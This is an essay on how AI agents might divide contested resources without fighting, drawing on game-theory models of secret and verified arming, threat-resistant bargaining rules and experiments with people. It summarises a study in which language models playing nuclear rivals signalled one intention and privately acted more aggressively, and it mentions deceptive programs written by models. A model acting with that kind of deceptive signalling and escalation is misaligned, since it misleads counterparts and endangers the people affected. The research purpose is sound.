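Other changes to the contest can make the waste much worse:

- With ten agents instead of two, each spends 9. Together they use up 90 of the 100, and each keeps 1.
- If shares depend on the square of arming, so that spending twice as much as the rival gives odds of four to one, two agents spend 50 each and keep nothing. A settlement that responds sharply to small differences in test scores would have a similar effect.

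The net loss doesn't shrink much if arms have other uses. An agent's skill at breaking into computers, for example, may also be valuable in ordinary security work. But if each agent recovered half of its spending through such work, it would spend 50 instead of 25, and its net loss would still be 25.

### When arming is secret

In the contest, each side can see how much the other has armed. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, study the case where neither can. Two players each decide in secret whether to arm, at a fixed cost. They then make simultaneous demands. If the demands add up to no more than the prize, each player gets what it demanded plus half of anything left over. Otherwise they fight, and the war destroys part of the prize.

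Suppose that in this model the prize is 100, war destroys a fifth of it, an armed player beats an unarmed one 80 per cent of the time, and arming uses up 9. A fight between a strong (armed) player and a weak (unarmed) one is worth 64 to the strong player and 16 to the weak one. A fight between equals is worth 40 to each.

Without talks, strong players demand 64 and weak ones demand 36. Two weak players get 50 each, a strong and a weak player split the prize 64 to 36, and two strong players fight. Arming becomes less attractive as more players do it, because strong players are then more likely to meet each other. The share of players who arm settles at half, where a strong player averages 52, or 43 after paying for its arms, the same as a weak player. A quarter of encounters then end in war.

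Now the players talk before making their demands, and each tells the other whether it is strong. Two players that both claim to be strong sometimes agree on an even split and otherwise fight, and the fights discourage weak players from lying. If two strong players settled one time in ten and half the players still chose to arm, war would fall from 25 to 22.5 per cent of encounters.

But the talks have also made arming safer. Only the chance of fighting another strong player discourages a player from arming, and when arming costs 9, that chance has to be 50 per cent. Since some strong pairs now settle, more players have to arm to keep the chance that high. The proportion that arm rises to about 56 per cent, and war breaks out in 28 per cent of encounters. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that whenever the cost of arming is neither too high nor too low, any direct talks that would reduce war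 at a given level of arming lead to more arming, more war and lower payoffs.

A mediator can avoid this by asking each player how strong it is, keeping the answers secret from the other player, and then proposing a division. When a strong player faces a weak one, the mediator usually proposes 64 to 36 but occasionally proposes an even split. It also sometimes proposes an even split to two strong players. A strong player offered an even split therefore can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. On average, a fight would be worth exactly 50 to it, so it accepts.

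Weak players therefore do better than they would without the mediator, while strong players get no more than they could by fighting. Fewer players arm, and fewer encounters end in war. The mediator must be able to abandon the talks when both players claim to be strong, which in the example it does about five times in six. It doesn't need to be able to punish arming, or even to aim to prevent it. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that even an institution that set out to limit arming could do no better, unless it had inside information or money of its own to give out.

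### What verification changes

Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether better ways of observing arms would increase or reduce arming. Extending their model with the same numbers can give a partial answer.

Suppose first that players can verify each other's strength and divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, so nobody fights. A player that arms gets 80 instead of 50 against a weak opponent, and 50 instead of 20 against a strong one. Arming gains it 30 either way and uses up 9, so everyone arms and each player ends up with 41, which is 2 less than without talks or verification. By preventing war, verification also removes the risk that kept half the players from arming.

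Suppose instead that the players prove their strength only to the mediator. The mediator no longer needs fights to keep reports honest, because players can't fake their strength. It can give two strong players an even split every time. When a strong player faces a weak one, it can propose 64 for the strong player and 36 for the weak one in nine cases out of 14, and an even split in the rest. This gives strong players just enough to stop them from fighting. Only a third of players then arm, nobody fights, and each player averages 47.

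| Arrangement | Players that arm | Encounters that end in war | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret strength, no talks | 50% | 25% | 43.0 |
| Secret strength, direct talks | 56% | 28% | 42.2 |
| Secret strength, mediator | 44% | 17% | 44.3 |
| Strength verified to the opponent, proportional division | 100% | 0% | 41.0 |
| Strength verified only to the mediator | 33% | 0% | 47.0 |

So the warning about direct talks also applies to open demonstrations, although the result is more arming but no war. Demonstrations to a confidential mediator avoid the problem. Secure multi-party computation could replace the mediator, since it can calculate a division from two secret scores, but it would have to blur the result enough that strong agents couldn't always identify weak opponents. The arrangement would also fail if agents could learn their opponents' strength in other ways.

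The choice of division matters even when everything is visible. If arming costs 20 instead of 9, nobody arms in the game without talks, because arming in secret and then fighting a weak opponent leaves a player with only 44, while each keeps 50 if neither arms. A proportional division based on verified strength creates an arms race here. A player that arms alone gets 80 and keeps 60, so both arm and each ends up with 30. But if strong players get only the 64 that a fight is worth to them, arming alone leaves a player with 44, so neither arms.

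### Doves, hawks and deterrents

Other models assume that all sides can see each other's arms. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007), two countries choose how much to arm, observe each other's choice and then decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they start again in the next period.

When war is neither very cheap nor ruinous, the countries cannot settle on a single level of arms. If both were heavily armed, one could save money by cutting back slightly without provoking an attack. If both were lightly armed, one could gain by building a large army and attacking. Jackson and Morelli show that the equilibrium must include three kinds of choice:

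- Doves arm lightly, never attack and sometimes suffer an attack.
- Hawks arm heavily and attack doves.
- Deterrents arm enough that some countries that attack doves leave them alone, but would do better with other levels of arms if they faced only weaker opponents.

In a version with just three levels of arms, making hawks more likely to beat doves leads to less war, because more countries choose the deterrent level. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, similarly argues that better offensive weapons can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, contrary to the usual view that they make the world more dangerous.

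Jackson and Morelli then give doves some chance of avoiding war through a binding agreement that gives a hawk the least it will accept. War becomes less common overall, but hawks become more common and deterrents rarer, so war is more likely whenever no agreement is available. Up to a certain point, the countries' total welfare doesn't change, because extra arming cancels out what they save by fighting less. Jackson and Morelli find that records from 1816 to 2000 fit their predictions about settlement, though much else changed in that time.

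In *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2022) give a similar warning about outside intervention. In their model, interventions that indiscriminately make war less destructive also make it more likely. Most interventions leave the expected loss from war unchanged and affect only the terms of peace.

The order in which the sides arm can affect whether they fight. Jackson and Morelli contrast their results with a 1993 model by Powell, in which countries take turns to adjust their arms and decide whether to attack. In that model, each country arms enough to withstand the other's response, and they never fight. AI agents could perhaps come closer to this by monitoring each other continuously and responding to a build-up before an attack, but they would still have to spend resources on arms.

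That expense can undermine peace. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that arm both to deter attacks and to get their way on disputed issues. Arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for it, so it has less to lose by attacking. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too. The two states can limit this competition by cooperating, but only as far as the danger of war allows. This cycle of arming doesn't depend on uncertainty about either state's intentions, so verified demonstrations would not remove it.

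### The ability to harm

An agent can also improve its bargaining position without becoming more likely to win. Suppose two agents are evenly matched and each would lose 10 in a fight over a prize of 100. Both prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 60 to fighting. A then builds a weapon that raises B's losses from 10 to 30 but doesn't change either agent's chance of winning. B would now accept as little as 20, so A's share could range from 40 to 80, and the midpoint of the bargaining range moves from 50 to 60.

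If the agents always split at the midpoint, A would spend up to 10 on this weapon, and so would B, whether or not A already had one. If both build it, the midpoint returns to 50, neither has gained anything from what it spent, and a war would now destroy 60 instead of 20. The greater losses make both agents more reluctant to fight, but they also make a war much worse if one starts by mistake or because both sides have locked in incompatible demands.

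For AI agents, harming a rival may be much easier than defeating it. Wrecking a data centre takes less skill than capturing it in working order, and threatening something the rival values outside the dispute might be easier still. One participant in an online discussion of merging AI systems accepts that such threats would work. In their example, if a paperclip-making AI had a button to destroy half of what the other side valued, the merged system would make more paperclips than it would have without the button.

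Dividing by win probability does better here than splitting at the midpoint because it rewards only the ability to win. The odds stay at 50 to 50 whatever weapons the agents build to hurt each other, so building them doesn't increase either agent's share. However, it is hard to get an agent with such a weapon to accept this division. An even split gives A more than the 40 it could expect from a fight, but A might hold out for more because it knows that B has more to fear.

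### Giving strength less weight

The agents could also reduce the reward for being able to win. Suppose they divide half the prize equally and the other half in proportion to arming. Arms then affect the division of only 50 of the 100, so each agent spends 12.5 on arms and is left with 37.5, compared with 25 under the fully proportional rule.

The rule works only if a strong agent prefers it to war. If war destroys 40 per cent of a prize worth 100, an agent that wins with probability p expects 60p from fighting and 25 + 50p from the rule. Even an agent that is certain to win does better under the rule, getting 75 instead of 60. The agents could go further and divide 80 per cent of the prize equally. Each would then spend only 5 on arms and keep 45.

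In general, every agent will prefer the rule to fighting as long as the part divided equally is no more than twice the proportion of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy only 10 per cent, the agents can divide no more than a fifth of the prize equally, and each will spend 20 on arms. The agents can therefore give strength less weight when war is more destructive.

In the example, dividing the whole prize equally would give an agent reason to arm and attack if its opponent had no arms. If neither agent has any arms, each gets 50. But an agent that buys a few arms while its opponent has none is certain to win a war, which is worth 60 less the small amount it spent. A little arming on both sides would make attacks unprofitable, but each agent would then want to save money by cutting back slightly. Much like Jackson and Morelli's countries, the agents would have no single level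 of arms on which they could settle.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three established bargaining rules that rely on threats to different degrees. Two agents claim the same land. Each first divides its resources between arms and production, and then they share the land according to the rule. The rules use each agent's threat payoff, which is what it could expect from a war, and its ideal payoff, which is what it would get if the other side received just enough to avoid war.

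- Split-the-surplus gives both agents the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice makes both fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes each agent's gain over its threat payoff the same fraction of the most it could gain.

When the agents are identical, they arm most under split-the-surplus and least under equal sacrifice. Each always ends up with half the land, so the rule with the least arming is best for both. Arming directly raises an agent's own threat payoff. Under equal sacrifice, arming helps mainly by lowering the other side's ideal payoff, which changes the division less.

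The rules give different divisions because of diminishing returns. Suppose there are 100 units of land, each agent's output is the square root of the land it holds, and one agent would win a war for all of it 80 per cent of the time. The stronger agent gets about 88 units under split-the-surplus, 82 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 76 under equal sacrifice. But if each extra unit were worth as much as the last to both agents, as in the running example, all three rules would give the same division. Two agents that want as much computing capacity as possible would therefore gain nothing by switching rules.

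Anbarci and colleagues also find that when the agents are very different, there may be no rule that both prefer. This is a serious limitation, because strength matters most to the division when the agents are unequal. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends their work to rivals that can trade with each other. If the gains from trade are large, at least one of the equal sacrifice and split-the-surplus rules can support peace without any arming.

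### Refusing to pay for threats

Some writers on AI have looked for rules under which threats earn nothing. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous Diffractor starts from a standard method in which each side names a strategy it would follow if talks failed. The bargain then builds on the outcome those strategies would produce together, so an agent can improve its terms by naming a strategy that would badly hurt the other side. Diffractor suggests using "kinder" fallback points instead, but treats the problem as still open. One candidate is a pair of fallback strategies that each side would want to follow if it expected the other to follow its own.

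The ROSE value, a later proposal in the same series, makes resistance to threats a formal requirement. If every player in any game gains a button that destroys some of what the other players value, the solution must still give everyone the same payoff as it did without the buttons. A would therefore gain nothing from adding a weapon that only hurt B. But seizing the prize benefits the agent that does it, so this requirement doesn't settle how much the ability to win should count.

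A rule that discourages threats by ignoring them could also discourage useful investments. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away would only hurt the customer, so under the ROSE value she should pay a cent for it, and the baker can't recover the dollar he spent on ingredients. He could solve this by asking her to commit to a price before he bakes. An agent that built something useful before negotiating would have the same problem.

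The proposal also may not resist threats well enough, particularly conditional ones, according to thought experiments its author describes. The author reports a better candidate, but it still needs a lot of work. A game can also have several ROSE solutions, and the players then have to bargain over which one to use.

An agent also needs a way to make a rival respect such a rule. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that an agent should never let an opponent gain by demanding more than the agent considers fair. In the example of the weapon, B might consider 50 a fair share for A, while A demands 60. If B accepts that demand slightly less than half the time and otherwise fights, A averages just under 50, because A gets only 40 from a fight. A would do better to ask for 50, which B always accepts, so A gains nothing from having the weapon.

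If A doesn't back down, the policy leaves B with about 30 on average, compared with 40 if B gave in. B therefore has to commit to the policy in advance, and A has to know about the commitment before locking in its own demand. Risking the loss may be worthwhile for an agent that expects to meet many rivals, because they would learn not to build such weapons.

### Why pay for strength at all?

The argument for dividing resources by strength is that strong agents will accept the result. In the running example, a strong agent can get 70 by fighting a weak one. A rule that gives it 60 may be fairer and may discourage arming, but it will lead to war unless the strong agent has already bound itself to the rule. A strong agent that expects to profit from taking the prize will attack even if the weak one refuses on principle to reward threats.

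But this argument justifies giving the strong agent only 70, not the 80 it would get from a proportional division. The extra 10 is its half of what peace saves, and a rule that gave all those savings to the weak agent would be just as peaceful. That rule would also reduce the reward for strength, since a strong agent facing a weak one would get 20 more than an even split instead of 30 more.

The best time to agree on such a rule is before anyone has armed. In the online discussion of merging AI systems, one participant objects that offering a paperclip-making AI concessions in proportion to the resources needed to defeat it would encourage it to build weapons until it got the best possible terms. Another replies that it wouldn't need to build anything, because the two sides could predict how the arms race would end, bargain on that basis, and avoid both the race and the war.

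In the contest at the start of this section, agreeing on an even split at once would leave each agent with 50 instead of 25. But each would then be tempted to arm in secret and attack. If war destroys 40 per cent of the prize, an agent that attacks an unarmed rival gets 60 instead of 50. To make the agreement hold, each agent would have to post a deposit worth more than 10 or let its rival check that it isn't arming, which is difficult if it can hide its weapons.

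An agent can also gain by manipulating predictions of its strength. If agents divide resources according to how strong each could become, one might build data centres it has no other use for, just to show how quickly it could arm.

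## What happens when people or AI agents can settle without fighting?

The case for settlement so far rests mostly on models of agents that calculate well and expect others to do so too. Experiments with people and with language models can test parts of that case. They show how often real players accept a settlement that leaves them better off than fighting, and what they do when they can either prove something or conceal it.

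### A coin flip before the contest

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, recruited 180 students at an American university to compete in pairs for a prize of 100 tokens. A fight worked like the arming contest in the previous section, except that tokens bought a chance of winning the whole prize instead of a share of it. The strong player's tokens also counted four times as much as the weak player's in unequal pairs, and one and a half times as much in nearly equal ones. In half the sessions, the players could first agree to let a fair coin flip decide. If both agreed, the computer awarded the prize and neither spent any tokens; otherwise, they fought.

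In an unequal pair, rational players would each spend 16. The strong player would win 80 per cent of the time and average 64, so it should refuse a coin flip worth 50. In a nearly equal pair, each would spend 24 and the strong player would average only 36, so it should accept. The weak player should accept in both cases.

| | Unequal pairs | Nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate of fighting when a coin was available | 100% | 0% |
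| Actual rate of fighting | 63% | 40% |
| Strong players who refused the coin | 60% | 33% |
| Weak players who refused the coin | 6% | 13% |
| Average left of the prize after spending, no coin | 54.8 | 44.9 |
| Average left of the prize after spending, coin available | 76.1 | 75.8 |

The option of a coin flip considerably reduced losses from fighting in both kinds of pair, even where theory predicted no reduction. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that part of the gap between prediction and result is unavoidable, because any mistake moves the rate away from the predicted 0 or 100 per cent. Strong players in unequal pairs also refused the coin flip more often in later rounds, so inexperience may explain some of the unexpected peace.

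The fights between nearly equal players are more worrying for the proposal. Both players knew how strong the other was, and the computer enforced the result of the flip, so neither private information nor a commitment problem can explain these fights. Strong players averaged about 32 tokens from them, while a flip was worth 50. Fights were also more wasteful than the theory predicts. In unequal pairs without a coin, weak players spent about 24 tokens instead of the predicted 16, and on average made a small loss.

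The proposed settlement would reflect each side's odds of winning a fight, which a fair coin does not. In an unequal pair, a coin weighted to those odds would be worth 80 to the strong player and 20 to the weak one, compared with 64 and 4 from a fight. Any coin that gives the strong player between a 64 and a 96 per cent chance of winning should be better for both than fighting. Kimbrough and colleagues note that some acceptable coin exists for every costly conflict, but they tested only the fair one. Their players also kept the same partner for 15 rounds, so those who refused the coin may have been trying to influence later rounds.

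### How people read silence

If agents can prove their strength, unraveling depends on rivals treating silence as a sign of weakness. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this inference in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average.

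In the earlier example with three levels of strength, only weak agents end up silent, and each gets 20. Suppose the rival mistakenly gives a silent agent 35. The weak agent gains 15 by staying silent, and the rival keeps 65, less than the 70 it could expect from a fight. The mistake changes how much each side gets, but it doesn't cause a war here.

Two agents facing their first serious dispute would have no repeated feedback to learn from. But the receivers in this experiment were people, and an AI agent might draw the inference more reliably. The game also didn't include fighting, so it can't show whether a strong sender would rather keep a secret and attack.

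### Rehearsing a lawsuit

Courts have tried something close to a simulated war. In a summary jury trial, lawyers for each side present a short version of their case to a real jury, which gives an advisory verdict. The two sides then negotiate, knowing what one jury thought, and can still insist on a full trial. Judge Thomas Lambros held the first one in Ohio in March 1980, with an hour for each side and no witnesses.

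*Summary Jury Trials in the Northern District of Ohio* (Jacoubovitch and Moore, 1982) covers the first 37 cases that the court assigned to summary jury trial, a form of mock trial. Eleven settled before the mock trial. Of the 26 that went through it, 17 (65 per cent) settled before a full trial began, six were still in negotiation, and three had gone to trial or were waiting for one. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have settled anyway.

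The mock verdict could also be badly wrong. In one case the mock jury awarded $850 to a plaintiff who had demanded $60,000, and the jury at the full trial awarded $25,000. A settlement based on the mock verdict would have avoided the trial, but it would have been far from what the plaintiff could expect to win there. Parties could agree in advance to be bound by the mock verdict, but Jacoubovitch and Moore report that none did.

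Alfini's *Summary Jury Trials in State and Federal Courts* compared two programs in Florida. In the voluntary state court program, 33 of 43 cases (77 per cent) settled after a mock trial and four went to a full trial. In the mandatory federal court program, 29 of 51 (57 per cent) settled and seven went to a full trial. Most of the rest were still pending. In both programs, more than four-fifths of the lawyers who answered thought their case would probably have gone to trial without the mock trial. This is some evidence that the mock trials helped, though it relies on participants' judgments in hindsight.

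Agents may well make better use of a demonstration they choose freely, but the Florida figures cannot establish that. The federal cases were older and more complex than the state ones, and their average mock award was about 12 times as large. They also took longer to rehearse. Of the federal lawyers, 57 per cent said the procedure had increased the hours they billed, while 78 per cent of the state lawyers said it had reduced them.

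The lawyers' complaints closely match the problems that theory predicts for capability demonstrations:

- **Secrecy.** A lawyer in Illinois refused to take part because he would have had to reveal his trial strategy. The judge held him in contempt of court, but an appeals court overturned the decision.
- **Spying.** Some Florida lawyers thought that opponents used mock trials to learn about the other side's case or to practise their own. One judge turned down a request for a mock trial because he suspected this.
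- **Distortion.** One defence lawyer said that his opponent had taken such an extreme position that he had to do the same. The verdict came out below the lowest figure under discussion, and he told his client that it would not help them settle.
- **Prediction.** Judge Richard Posner argued that jurors who see no witnesses can judge only the lawyers, and that a single verdict says little if another jury might have decided differently.

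A binding agreement signed before the mock trial would make spying less useful, because the spy could no longer go on to a full trial. But it would make distortion more rewarding, because the mock trial's verdict would decide the case.

The verdicts affected bargaining. In one federal case, the defendant had offered $300,000 before the mock trial. After the jury found no liability, the defendant cut the offer to $25,000, and the case settled for $60,000. But in the state cases for which Alfini had figures, the average settlement was midway between the two sides' earlier offers, so the parties might have reached much the same terms by splitting the difference.

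### Language models in a nuclear crisis

The evidence from AI agents is less encouraging. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of their intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Random accidents occasionally made an action more severe than the leader had chosen.

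The models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time, but some of the mismatches were calculated deception. Claude matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust, but it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced once a crisis reached nuclear levels. Gemini matched its signals only half the time. These results support Fearon's point that a rival should give little weight to a signal that anyone can send.

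No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

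Payne also found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and that conflict accelerated when both sides had high credibility. This is a warning for the proposal, which relies on credible information to bring about a settlement. But in Payne's study, credibility meant a model's record of doing what it had announced. The models could not prove their strength to each other, and they had no binding division to accept once they believed each other's claims.

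The models also misread evidence they had. In one game limited to 12 turns, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won the game. GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline and none of those without one.

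Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to learn to give in than to escalate, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. Another possible explanation is that the rules made every game end with a winner and a loser, so a compromise that left both sides better off than a war might not have counted as a success for either. In some scenarios, the models were also told that they could lose their allies by backing down. The results cover only three models in 21 games of this kind, and a model that could keep 80 per cent of a prize by signing an agreement might behave quite differently.

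### Language models that read each other's programs

Binding commitments are easier to study in open-source games, where each player submits a program that the other can read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They tested how well the models could predict and classify what a program would do, then had the models play in pairs and in simulated populations where successful strategies spread. Some programs were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

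*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, which reached a similar idea independently, credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first showing that a language model can act as an approximate interpreter of another player's program. An agent that can read unfamiliar code would not need the exact match between programs that the original form of program equilibrium requires. But an approximate reading can be wrong, and the deceptive programs show that a model may try to exploit such errors.

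Open-source games reveal how a player will choose its moves, but they don't require the player to prove how likely it would be to win a fight. Neither these experiments nor Payne's let AI agents prove their strength and then commit to a binding division based on it.

### A direct test

An experiment could put those pieces together by giving some players a secret advantage and varying how they can prove it. One version, using the numbers from the running example, would work as follows:

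1. Two players, a challenger and a defender, dispute a prize of 100. Half the challengers privately learn that they have an advantage, which raises their chance of winning a fight from 50 to 80 per cent.
2. Depending on the group, the challenger may or may not be able to prove this. In some groups, a defender that sees the proof can cancel the advantage, as a rival might patch a flaw in its software.
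3. The computer proposes 80 to 20 if the challenger has proved an advantage that still exists, and an even split otherwise.
4. If either player refuses, they fight and each loses 10.

In one group, both players sign before the challenger proves anything. They are then bound by the computer's division, and the defender can't cancel the advantage. A second set of groups would follow the same rules, but challengers would decide whether to buy the advantage for 25 instead of getting it by chance. Rational players would produce these results:

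| What the challenger can do | Wars, advantage by chance | Combined payoff, advantage by chance | Combined payoff, advantage for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove nothing | 50% | 90 | 100 |
| Prove an advantage that the defender can then cancel | 50% | 90 | 100 |
| Prove an advantage that the defender can't cancel | 0% | 100 | 75 |
| Prove an advantage after both have signed | 0% | 100 | 75 |

A challenger with an advantage expects 70 from a fight, so it refuses an even split. As with the unpatched flaw, proving the advantage helps only if the defender can't cancel it or has already signed an agreement. Comparing the second and fourth groups would therefore show whether conditional disclosure works.

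The last column shows the danger of arming. Without useful proof, a challenger that buys the advantage and fights ends up with 45, less than an even split, so nobody buys it. With useful proof, the challenger gets 80 and keeps 55 after paying for the advantage, so everyone buys it. Nobody fights in either case, but with useful proof the players waste 25 on the advantage. The researchers could also test a division of 72 to 28. A challenger that already had the advantage would still do better than by fighting, but one that had to buy it first would keep only 47, less than an even split.

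Real players would probably be less consistent. If two groups fought 63 and 40 per cent of the time, as Kimbrough and colleagues' players did, researchers would need about 70 separate pairs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The players should earn what they keep, with no bonus for beating the other side, and should meet a new partner each time.

AI agents could play thousands of rounds cheaply, but many runs of one model show only how that model behaves, so the researchers would need several models from different developers. They should also vary the wording of the scenario. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the crisis was described.

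An experiment that assigns the odds of winning would test only whether agents can bargain. In a more demanding version, AI agents would defend real computer networks in a sealed environment and demonstrate their ability to attack them before dividing the prize. After the agents settled, the researchers could still run the fight many times and compare the results with the odds the agents had agreed on.
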